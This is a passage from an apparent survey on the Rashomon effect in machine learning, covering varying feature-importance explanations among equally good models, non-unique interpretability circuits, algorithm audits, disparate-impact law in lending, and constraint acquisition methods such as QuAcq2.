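Donnelly and colleagues then applied RID to 14,614 cells infected with HIV, looking for genes that predict high viral activity. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with importance above zero in 78.4% of the distribution. But in 96.2% of resamples the range of importance included zero, which means that at least one good tree gained nothing from the gene. This contradicts their claim of strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. A better reading is that the gene is useful to most good trees but necessary to few of the sets. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells can't show how much other people would differ. The result is still a reasonable way to choose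 which gene to test next.

### When an important variable is missing

Both methods assume that the records contain the features that matter. Suppose the day clerks flag payments from new accounts, the night clerks flag payments to foreign recipients, and the log doesn't record the shift. Then no rule set built from the recorded features describes all the flagging decisions, although each shift follows its own rule.

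Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, deal with this by making the Rashomon set large enough to include each of these separate rules. If each shift handles half the payments and the two rules disagree about 20% of them, each rule gets 10% of the whole log wrong. The analyst therefore accepts every model with an error of up to 10%, plus a correction for sampling error and any penalty on model size. The bounds on the true importance of feature j are

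[ min MR(f, j) − τ − α, max MR(f, j) + τ + α ]

Here α allows for error in estimating importance from limited data. τ allows for a difference between the groups, since the day clerks' rule might depend more on account age for daytime payments than for night-time ones.

The bounds hold with a chosen probability if the model class contains every group's rule and the analyst sets the error limit and τ high enough. The analyst can't check either value from the log, because both depend on the missing variable. Donnelly and colleagues tested the method by splitting each of four real datasets in half, labelling the halves with different trees and hiding which half each record came from. The bounds contained the true importance more often than the 80% target, but the test used the correct error limit and τ, which an analyst wouldn't know.

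The FICO data show how an analyst might use the method without knowing these values. The best small tree has an error of 29%, and every nearly optimal tree relies on the external risk score, which banks often pay for. If the error limit rises to 32%, some acceptable trees don't use the score. Bounds that include zero only mean that the analysis can't rule out a replacement, so Donnelly and colleagues go too far when they conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score. Nobody has yet shown that a suitable feature exists.

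### How much do explanations vary in practice?

One good model can rank features very differently from a larger set of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* compares the order of feature importance from the best tree with the order from 10,000 good trees, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. The score was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset, 0.02 for one on metal annealing and −0.22 for one on bank customers. Using the best 100 trees instead of only the best one raised these scores to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so a fairly small collection can remove much of the discrepancy.

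A complete list of good trees still leaves out good models of other types. Ewald and colleagues compared such a list for COMPAS with a CASHomon set, their sample of good models of several types, mostly boosted trees and neural networks. They scaled importance so that each model's most important feature scored 1. One feature, based on the number of previous offences, scored near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed sample. This is probably because several features came from the same count, and a small tree has room for only one or two of them. An analyst who had seen only the trees would have thought the feature was either crucial or irrelevant.

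*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) studied models that identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action. The researchers kept 100 boosted-tree models and 32 neural networks, all within 5% of the best score for their type. For each scene, they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, to compare how the models ranked about 40 features. Agreement on the full ranking averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they counted only correct predictions, the figures rose to 0.40 and 0.14.

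These low scores partly reflect the many features that hardly matter, whose order may be close to random. The tree models agreed much more on which features were most influential. Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is a property of the problem itself, but one dataset and two types of model can't establish that. They also mention that the ambiguity could arise because the networks were larger than the task required.

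### Policies that behave identically

The same problem arises when a program makes a series of decisions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy an expert taxi driver in a simulation. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They checked the networks with a model checker, which works out every situation a network's decisions can lead to and how likely each one is, rather than relying on test drives. They found that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the jobs.

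Gross and colleagues then ranked ten features by how strongly small changes in each affected a policy's output. Fuel came second for some of the 82 policies, and the taxi's horizontal position did for others. They then tested five policies with different rankings on longer tasks. The table shows each policy's chance of finishing.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
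| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

So policies that no observer could tell apart on the original task differed greatly on a slightly longer one. It is less clear that the rankings were useful for predicting this, because Gross and colleagues didn't test whether a policy's ranking predicts when it will fail, or whether policies with the same ranking fail together. They also calculated the rankings over all the situations in the training data, including many that the taxi never reaches in the five-job task, so some of the differences in ranking may come from situations in which the policies would have acted differently anyway.

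### Can explanations tell good models apart?

If two models use different features, a good explanation method should reveal it. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose three principles for judging explanations of individual predictions:

- an explanation should depend on the case
- it should depend on the model, so that models with different mechanisms get different explanations
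- it should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs

Many existing scores compare an explanation with a supposedly correct one, and Rawal and colleagues show that this can hide differences between models. Suppose one linear model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. If a score checks only the order and signs of the features, the same explanation gets a perfect score for both models, even though the first feature matters more in the first model.

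*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes an alternative called AXE. For each case, AXE finds the records that are most similar on the few features the explanation ranks highest. It then uses the model's outputs on those records to predict the model's output on the case. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually correct. In tests with models built to mislead popular explanation methods, AXE always gave the correct explanation the higher score.

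However, AXE can't distinguish the bank's two rule sets. Suppose the software uses "large and online". An explanation that names size and how the customer opened the account scores 100%, because payments that match on both features always get the same output. An explanation that wrongly names size and account age also scores 100%, because the new accounts in this log are exactly the ones opened online. AXE uses only the records and the model's outputs on them, so an explanation gets the same score for any two models that give the same output on every record.

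Two of the principles conflict here. Model reliance can separate the two rule sets only because shuffling creates payments that the log doesn't contain, such as one from a new account opened at a branch. A method that ignores such payments as unrealistic also loses the evidence about which feature the software uses. Whether to include them depends on whether the bank expects to see them.

### Does access to a network's internals settle it?

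An analyst can also study a neural network's internal calculations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find a simple algorithm in them that explains the network's behaviour. Such an explanation can only support a claim about the model. Even a perfect account of a network that had learned "large and online" would be wrong about the desk. The claim about the model is also harder to settle than it seems.

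Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues followed the field's two main strategies to investigate which of these the network used and where.

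The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. This produced 85 circuits that worked perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and find neurons that correspond to its steps, checking that changing them changes the output as expected from the algorithm. Testing only two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

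As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

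Anyone can read every weight in these networks, so their arithmetic is known, but the tests don't single out the short description people want in its place. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that this doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for some purposes, but two explanations that work equally well today may lead people to change different neurons. The researchers also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

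Another reply is that many of these circuits are different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had the models copy a word fragment from earlier in the text and varied how common the fragments were. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare fragments generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules, so they can detect distinct mechanisms.

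Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the input text. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible because changing the examples may produce different forms of the same explanation, while changing the method produces competing explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence, so the extreme counts from tiny networks may not apply to every behaviour of a large one.

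Explanations can also vary with the choice of building blocks. Many researchers now describe a network in terms of directions in its activity instead of single neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the activity can be divided into directions in more than one way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that strict tests of whether an algorithm matches a network give only a yes or a no, so they can't show how close a partial explanation comes.

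### Models that people can read

A bank could avoid one of these problems, but not all of them, by using a short rule set instead of an opaque model. The text of the rules is the complete calculation, so the claim about the model is settled because no separate explanation could misdescribe it.

The other two claims are no easier to establish. "Large and online" is an easy rule to read, but reading it doesn't show that "large and new" fits the log just as well. Even *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, which argues for readable models, warns that measuring importance with a single model ignores the Rashomon effect. The small trees for COMPAS were all readable, yet they differed more on previous offences than the models in the mixed sample did.

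Someone from the compliance desk who reads the rule "the customer opened the account online" can still say, from their knowledge of the desk, that it has never checked this. A reader without that knowledge would have no reason to doubt the rule.

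## Can an audit establish which rules a system follows?

An outside auditor, such as a regulator, usually lacks the compliance desk's knowledge of its own rules. What the auditor can establish depends on whether the bank hands over past decisions, lets the auditor submit test cases, or gives access to the model and the record of how developers trained it.

### Three kinds of access

In the earlier example, the software uses "large and online", and the log shows that customers opened every new account online and every old one at a branch. The table shows what an auditor needs to rule out four mistaken descriptions of the software and the bank.

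| Mistaken account | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| The software flags all large payments. | Past decisions: large payments from old accounts passed. |
| The software flags large payments from new accounts. | A test case: a large payment from a new account opened at a branch passes. |
| The software has two rules, "large and online" and "large, new and online". | The code: this longer wording gives the same output for every payment. |
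| The compliance desk cares how customers open their accounts. | Evidence from the desk itself. |

An accurate log of past decisions excludes every rule set that gets a recorded case wrong. The rule "large and new" matches every case in this log, so the log can't exclude it.

An auditor can tell two rule sets apart if they disagree about a case the auditor can submit. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible cases, so an auditor could submit them all and learn the software's complete behaviour without seeing any code. With 50 features there are far too many, so the auditor has to choose which cases to submit. The results apply to real payments only if the bank runs the same software on them and the software doesn't treat test cases differently.

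An auditor with access to the model can determine what a short rule set calculates, but several explanations may still fit a neural network, as they did for the tiny XOR networks. The training record can also show what the developers tried and rejected, which the finished model does not. If the choice between "large and online" and "large and new" depended on a random seed, the bank had no reason of its own to prefer either.

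### What a fidelity score can miss

When a system is too complex to read, an auditor may describe it with a short rule set and report the fidelity, which is how often the two give the same output. A rule set can have high fidelity and still omit an entire rule that the system follows.

Suppose the software flags 4% of all payments. It flags 3% because they are large and come from new accounts, and 1% because the customer lives in a particular postal district. The auditor's summary contains only the first rule and sets the cut-off for "large" slightly too low, so it also flags another 1% of all payments, which the software passes. The summary is wrong about 2% of payments, which gives it a fidelity of 98%, but it misses every payment flagged because of the district. A summary with no rules, which would flag nothing, would have a fidelity of 96%.

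A random sample of decisions seldom exposes the missing rule. The rule affects 1% of payments, so a sample of n payments has a 0.99ⁿ chance of including none of them, or 37% for 100 payments. A sample needs 299 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, the auditor would typically see about six mismatches in 300 payments, three from the missing rule and three from the cut-off, and might well dismiss all six as noise. For a rule that affects one payment in 100,000, the same chance would require a sample of about 300,000 payments.

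Auditors can learn more by scoring a summary separately on flagged and passed payments. The summary reproduces only 75% of the software's flags, so an auditor should look at the 25% it misses. Auditors should also check fairness separately, because equally faithful summaries of the same system can make it look more or less fair.

### Checking individual decisions for consistency

An auditor can also ask whether an equally good model might have decided a particular case differently. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use a version of this question to choose which outputs a person should review.

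Their score combines two measures. The ensemble margin is the distance between the average probability from several good models and ½, the point at which the prediction changes. Local prediction variability is how much each model's output moves, on average, when the program alters the input slightly. For a case x, the score is

c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

where fₖ is one of the models, f̄ is their average and v is a slightly altered version of x. A case goes to a person if its score falls below a chosen threshold.

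Suppose five models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 that a payment is suspicious. The average is 0.8 and the margin is 0.3. If small alterations move the outputs by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. For another payment, the models give 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the margin is zero and the score is −0.05. A threshold of 0.2 would send only the second payment to a person.

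Banerjee and colleagues tested the score on four tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer will take out a term deposit. For each combination of task and language model, they trained many versions from different random seeds and kept 100 with an error within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 random groups of each size from one to 30 and compared each group's results with those of all 100 models.

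The main results are for the sentence pairs, where the combined 100 models got about 17.4% of cases wrong. The threshold could send at most about 32% of cases to a reviewer (the error rate plus 15 percentage points). With all 100 models, about 15% of the errors went unreviewed, compared with about 25% with three models and about 40% with one. Reviewing a random 32% of cases would leave 68% of errors unreviewed, so the score is clearly useful. The unreviewed errors with all 100 models were still 2.6% of all cases (15% of 17.4%), or about 11 of the 408 pairs, though Banerjee and colleagues describe the remaining risk as close to zero.

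Banerjee and colleagues also prove that small groups of models tend to give high scores to cases that score highly under the whole Rashomon set, but the guarantee is weak for groups of practical size. If individual models can differ from the average by up to 0.1, and the score may fall short by only the 0.01 allowed in the experiments, it takes almost 3,000 models to bring the formula's first error term down to 5%. Small groups did much better in the experiments, where ten models were enough for most of the improvement.

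The score tracked five existing measures of disagreement better than the tested alternatives, though it doesn't measure disagreement directly. Four models that give 1, 1, 1 and 0 have the same margin as four that all give 0.75. If local variability is also equal, the two groups get the same score, even though one model in the first group contradicts the others.

A low score shows an auditor that a decision may depend on which good model the firm happened to use, but not which rule produced the decision. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models can agree and all be wrong. If all 100 models had learned to flag customers from one postal district, they would agree about those customers, and the audit would probably send none of those cases to a human reviewer.

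### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disagreement between good models also gives a firm room to choose. Suppose a lender wants accurate predictions of who will repay, and wants approval rates for two groups to be as close as possible. In the notation used for the Rashomon set, the search is

minimise D(f) over f in F, subject to L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where D(f) is the gap between the groups' approval rates. Ganesh and colleagues list Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) and Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) among the studies of how fairness varies across good models. The 2021 study also deals with a difficulty peculiar to lending, which is that a lender learns who repays only among the people it approved.

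Consider 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 in each group would repay.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Creditworthy people rejected | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 women | 10% | 20 points |
| Model 2 | 50 | 50 | 10 men, 10 women | 10% | 0 points |

Neither model approves anyone who would default. Model 2 closes the gap by spreading the same number of mistakes differently.

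The error rate limits how far a model's approval gap can differ from the gap in actual repayment rates. For two groups of equal size, the difference is at most twice the error rate. It can reach 20 percentage points at an error rate of 10%, as in Model 1, but only two points at 1%. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, acknowledge this limit and reply that models in areas covered by civil rights law often have high error rates, which leaves room for improvement.

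They also write that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". That is plausible for large model classes but too strong for a small set of readable rules, because a model can shift mistakes from some people to others only if its features distinguish them. The bank's four perfect rule sets all make the same decisions on the log, so choosing among them can't change how any group in the log is treated.

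The best practical evidence in Black and colleagues' paper comes from Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loans. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. The monitor then tried different subsets of input features and different training settings, and compared the resulting models on Upstart's own main performance measure, allowing for statistical uncertainty. According to Black and colleagues, the search found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance, even though it covered only part of the development process. They say it covered every possible subset of features, which is feasible only with a small number of features or feature groups, since 30 already have about a billion subsets.

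### Should a firm have to justify its choice?

US law traditionally handles such disparities in three steps under the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group. The plaintiff first shows that a practice has this effect. The firm then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the firm succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would meet the same need with less disparity.

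Black and colleagues argue that the second step should include the search for alternatives. A firm can hardly call a model necessary if it could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The firm also has the data and staff to search, which a rejected applicant lacks. They would therefore require the firm to show that it made a reasonable search, and to explain why it didn't use any fairer, equally accurate model it found.

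This proposal has some legal history. After the Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in 1971, several lower courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975, the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the task of the person suing, and this became the usual approach. The federal housing department adopted it in 2013, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A duty of reasonable search partly addresses that concern, because the firm has to document what it tried rather than prove that nothing better exists.

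One objection is that the search may select a model whose measured gap is small by luck. Suppose a firm tests 100 models on 500 people from each group, and every model has a true approval gap of ten points. With approval rates near 50%, chance alone shifts a measured gap by about three points in a typical test. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap among the 100 models would be only about two points. In practice the models are tested on the same people, so their errors are correlated and the smallest gap is understated by less. Ganesh and colleagues similarly warn that selecting among many trained models risks overfitting. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of people and measure its gap and accuracy again on another, and an auditor should ask for that second measurement.

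Cost is a weaker objection. Developers already train many versions of a model to find an accurate one, and calculating one more number for each version adds little cost. Black and colleagues concede that a wider search could cost more than some firms can afford, so they ask only for a reasonable search. A firm could also avoid the duty by defining "equally good" so narrowly that no alternative qualifies, so they would require the firm to justify its performance measure. The tolerance and the menu of rules need justifying too, because both determine which alternatives the search can find.

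The hardest objection is legal. A firm can't measure a gap between groups without information or estimates about who belongs to them, and choosing a model because of race or sex may be unlawful. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that lenders are arguing in court that the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices. The reply is that the selected model applies the same neutral criteria to every applicant and never receives the protected trait as an input. That answers the concern about how the model treats individuals, but it doesn't settle whether a firm may pick the criteria because of their effect on groups.

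### The current status of disparate-impact rules

US federal policy has moved sharply against the duty that Black and colleagues proposed. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and states that the Act does not provide for it. The Bureau made the change partly because it worried that liability for effects leads lenders to consider protected traits. The change took effect on 21 July, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association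 of community developers sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Disparate-impact claims are still available in employment, where Congress wrote them into law in 1991, and in housing, where the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. But federal agencies are withdrawing from enforcement. The housing department, HUD, proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact regulations, and Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has ended its disparate-impact enforcement. Some states are doing the opposite. New Jersey has its rule, and fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State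 Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Where disparate-impact law still applies, a firm can't fully defend a model by showing that its rules predict well. Another model may be equally accurate with a smaller disparity, and the third step of the legal test lets the person suing show this.

Under the CFPB's reading, a lender is still liable for neutral criteria that stand in for protected traits if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people. A model can't reveal that intention by itself. Suppose an auditor finds the postal-district rule in a lender's software. Test cases can confirm that the software applies the rule, but only other evidence can show why. The training record may show that developers had an equally accurate model without the rule and rejected it after seeing the effect on a protected group. That would be evidence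 of intent, though developers can know about an effect without aiming for it. If they never looked, the record would contain no such evidence. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes unintentional but avoidable disparities as the more likely problem with algorithms, and an intent standard doesn't cover those.

### Does a reason from one good model satisfy the duty to explain?

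Lenders in the United States must still give reasons when they turn someone down. The April 2026 rule did not amend § 1002.9 of Regulation B (CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*), which requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

Suppose one model rejects an applicant for using too much of her available credit, and an equally accurate model would reject her for having a short credit history. If the lender used the first model, only the first reason is acceptable. A reason taken from a summary that matches the lender's model in 98% of cases can also be wrong, because this applicant may be among the other 2%.

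So a reason that is true of one good model is enough if the lender used that model for the decision. The lender doesn't have to show that other good models rely on the same factor, or that the factor causes people to default. If a second model would have approved the loan, the lender's notice would still be adequate, and the applicant would have no way of knowing how close the decision was.

Even a single model can yield different principal reasons for the same decision, because the commentary allows different methods for picking them. A lender may compare an applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 40, her largest shortfall is in income. If the averages near the pass mark are 25 and 45,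 her largest shortfall under the second method is in credit history.

A correct reason for a decision may also be poor advice. Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed a decision, often fail when another good model replaces the first. The applicant could pay down her credit cards, apply again after the lender has updated its model, and be rejected for her short credit history.

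Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a broader right to an explanation. A person can ask for one when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those for detecting financial fraud, so it would cover the loan example and probably not the bank's payment checks. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027.

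Here too, the reason has to be true of the system the organisation used. Unlike the US notice, Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, so a lender would have to explain whether the software decided alone or staff could overrule it. The article doesn't expressly require the lender to disclose that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. An applicant could argue that an explanation without that fact is not "meaningful", but the article's wording doesn't settle the point.

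## What further evidence tells rival rule sets apart?

A test case can separate two rule sets only if they disagree about it. For example, "large and new" and "large and online" disagree about a large payment from a new account opened at a branch. Choosing among many rivals therefore requires finding such cases and someone or something that can give the right answer.

### Choosing the next question

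When many rival rule sets are equally likely, the best question divides them as evenly as possible. The detour on the 3×3 grid left eight possible sets of forbidden cells, because each of the three top cells could be allowed or forbidden. If someone who knows the rule says whether the top-middle cell is allowed, four sets remain whatever the answer. Asking about the other two cells in turn leaves two sets, then one. No method can guarantee to identify the right set in fewer than three yes-or-no questions, because two answers have only four combinations.

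Asking whether people may walk along the whole top row would split the eight rule sets less evenly. Only one set allows this, so a "yes" would leave just that set, while a "no" would leave seven and could require three more questions.

The best question also depends on how likely each rival is. Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, estimate this from the rules their program has already confirmed or deleted in the same problem. The program puts many unlikely rules into one question, because the answer will probably be "yes", which deletes them all. It tests likely rules in small groups, so that only a few rules could explain a "no". This method needed up to 72% fewer questions than earlier ones.

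### Version spaces and convergence

Tsouros and colleagues study constraint acquisition, in which a program learns the constraints of a puzzle or scheduling problem, often by asking a person or another program about example cases. The version space is the set of candidate rule sets that fit every answer so far. If it is not empty, it is the Rashomon set with error as the loss and a tolerance of zero.

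The program has converged on a rule set L when every rule set L′ left in the version space satisfies

sol(L′) = sol(L)

where sol(L) is the set of cases that L permits. Several wordings can remain after convergence, as with the two diagonal rules in Sudoku, but they all permit the same cases.

To prove convergence, the program has to show that no remaining question could separate the candidates, which can be slow. Tsouros and Stergiou (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition*, report that one well-known program, QuAcq, can take more than 30 minutes to construct a single question near the end of learning Sudoku. If the program stops before it has a proof, researchers call the result premature convergence. The learned rules fit all the answers, but a rival set that permits different cases may fit them too.

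### How QuAcq2 finds a constraint

Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition*, describe QuAcq2, an improved version of QuAcq. It starts with a menu of candidate rules and an empty set of learned rules, then repeats these steps:

1. Construct a case that the learned rules accept and at least one candidate rejects.
2. Ask whether the case is allowed.
3. If the answer is "yes", delete every candidate that rejects the case.
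4. If the answer is "no", ask about smaller and smaller parts of the case until it is clear which variables the broken rule concerns. Then work out which rule it is and add it to the learned rules.

The fourth step uses partial queries, which fill in only some of the variables. A "yes" to a partial query means that nothing in it breaks a rule. It may still be impossible to fill in the remaining variables without breaking one, and finding out could be a hard problem in itself.

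Suppose a manager assigns each of five people, A to E, to one day of the week. The menu contains ten candidate rules, each of which forbids a different pair from working on the same day. The manager's only real rule is the one for B and D. QuAcq2 could proceed as follows.

| People assigned to Monday | Answer | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | no | at least one pair breaks a rule |
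| A, B, C | yes | delete the rules for AB, AC and BC |
| A, B, C, D | no | D can't work with A, B or C |
| A, B, D | no | D can't work with A or B |
| A, D | yes | delete AD; the rule must be BD |
| A, C, D, E (B on Tuesday) | yes | delete AE, CD, CE and DE |
| B, E (D on Tuesday) | yes | delete BE; no candidates remain |

In the third and fourth rows, "or" means that at least one of the pairs must be forbidden. Seven questions are enough to choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rule sets. If the menu had also included rules such as "B works earlier in the week than D", the program would have needed a few more questions about B and D to determine which rule applied.

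Halving keeps the search short. To find the variables of one broken rule, QuAcq2 needs at most about 2 × s × log₂ n questions, where s is the number of variables in the rule and n is the number in the case. For a rule about two people out of 1,000, this is about 40 questions. The total grows in proportion to

m log n + b

where m is the number of real constraints and b is the number of candidates on the menu, provided that no candidate concerns more than a fixed number of variables. The b is there because each "yes" deletes at least one candidate, so there can be at most b of them.

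### Why partial cases help so much

If the manager could judge only complete schedules, the number of questions might grow exponentially. Suppose a hospital has ten shifts and ten nurses, and exactly one nurse is qualified for each shift. There are ten billion (10¹⁰) ways to fill the shifts, and only one is acceptable. A "no" to a complete roster rules out only that roster, so a program might have to ask about almost all of them. With partial queries, it can ask whether a particular nurse may work a particular shift, and 100 such questions are enough to find the qualified nurse for every shift.

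A person can manage a hundred questions, but a polynomial number of questions can still be far too many. Balafas and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a related program, MQuAcq-2, needed 6,672 questions to learn 9×9 Sudoku from scratch. Software can answer that many. Bessiere and colleagues describe a company that hired a specialist to turn its expert system for finding electrical faults in Airbus aircraft into a set of constraints, and they suggest that a learning program could do this by questioning the expert system directly.

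### When the real constraint isn't on the menu

Bessiere and colleagues prove that QuAcq2 ends with a rule set equivalent to the real one, but only if the menu contains all the rules needed to express it. If the manager's real rule is that no more than three people can work on the same day, and the menu still contains only rules about pairs, the proof doesn't apply.

The manager says "no" to all five people on Monday, "yes" to A, B and C, and "no" to A, B, C and D. The program next asks about A, B and D, and the manager says "yes" because there are only three of them. The program has now deleted every pair among these four people except C and D, so it adds the rule that C and D can't work together. It never asks about C and D alone, because no other candidate could explain the answers.

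The learned rule is false even though every answer was correct. In other cases no candidate fits the answers, which Tsouros and Stergiou call a collapse. An analyst can tell from a collapse that the set of candidate rules is incomplete. QuAcq2 gives no such warning, because it is designed on the assumption that a correct rule set is available, and it returns the last remaining candidate. An easy safeguard is to ask about each learned rule in isolation. Here, a question about C and D alone would have exposed the mistake.

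### Testing coincidences from a few solutions

Examples and questions can be combined. Balafas and colleagues start with a few valid solutions and collect every pattern that holds in all of them, including coincidences such as the Sudoku diagonal. Their program then tests each pattern by asking about a case that breaks it but satisfies all the other patterns still under consideration. Finally, MQuAcq-2 learns any simple rules that are still missing.

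If the person says that the case is allowed, the program deletes the pattern. If the person says no, it raises the probability that the pattern is a real rule. A "no" isn't conclusive, because the case might also break a rule that isn't among the patterns. The program therefore multiplies the pattern's odds by only 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. A pattern that starts at 60% needs six such answers to pass the 90% threshold for acceptance. The starting figure comes from a classifier trained on other puzzles and scheduling problems to recognise what real rules usually look like.

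When Balafas and colleagues accepted each pattern after a single "no" answer, the final rules permitted only 48% of valid solutions to one problem and 36% of those to another.

The program also tries to repair rules that are nearly right. If it rejects "the total for these five people is at most 20", it tests the same limit with the first, middle or last person left out.

Balafas and colleagues tested the method on five problems, starting with five valid solutions for each. With the testing phase, the learned rules permitted all the valid solutions in a sample of 100 for every problem. The table compares these results with those obtained without the phase.

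| Problem | Questions with testing | Questions without testing | Valid solutions permitted without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Sudoku | 808 | 450 | 82% |
| Champions League schedule | 251 | 61 | 71% |
| Exam timetable | 172 | 124 | 64% |
| Allocating virtual machines | 351 | 145 | 39% |
| Nurse roster | 275 | 189 | 33% |

The exact figures are uncertain because a second table in the paper gives different results for the same setting, such as 11% instead of 39% for virtual machines. Both tables show a large benefit. The method also needs fewer questions when it has more examples, and with 50 solved Sudoku grids instead of five, it needed only 202.

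A perfect score on 100 solutions doesn't prove that the learned rules are equivalent to the real ones. If the learned rules wrongly rejected 3% of valid solutions, a random sample of 100 valid solutions would still include none of those about 5% of the time. For virtual machines, the program learned 77 rules, while the real set had 72. The extra five may be redundant, but Balafas and colleagues didn't check this formally.

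### Solutions of different sizes

Solutions to problems of several sizes can also separate rival rule sets, because a coincidence in a small puzzle may disappear in a larger one. Simonis (2026), in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*, uses this idea to learn rules that apply at any size. The program finds the patterns that hold at every size, then looks for a formula that gives the right numbers for each size.

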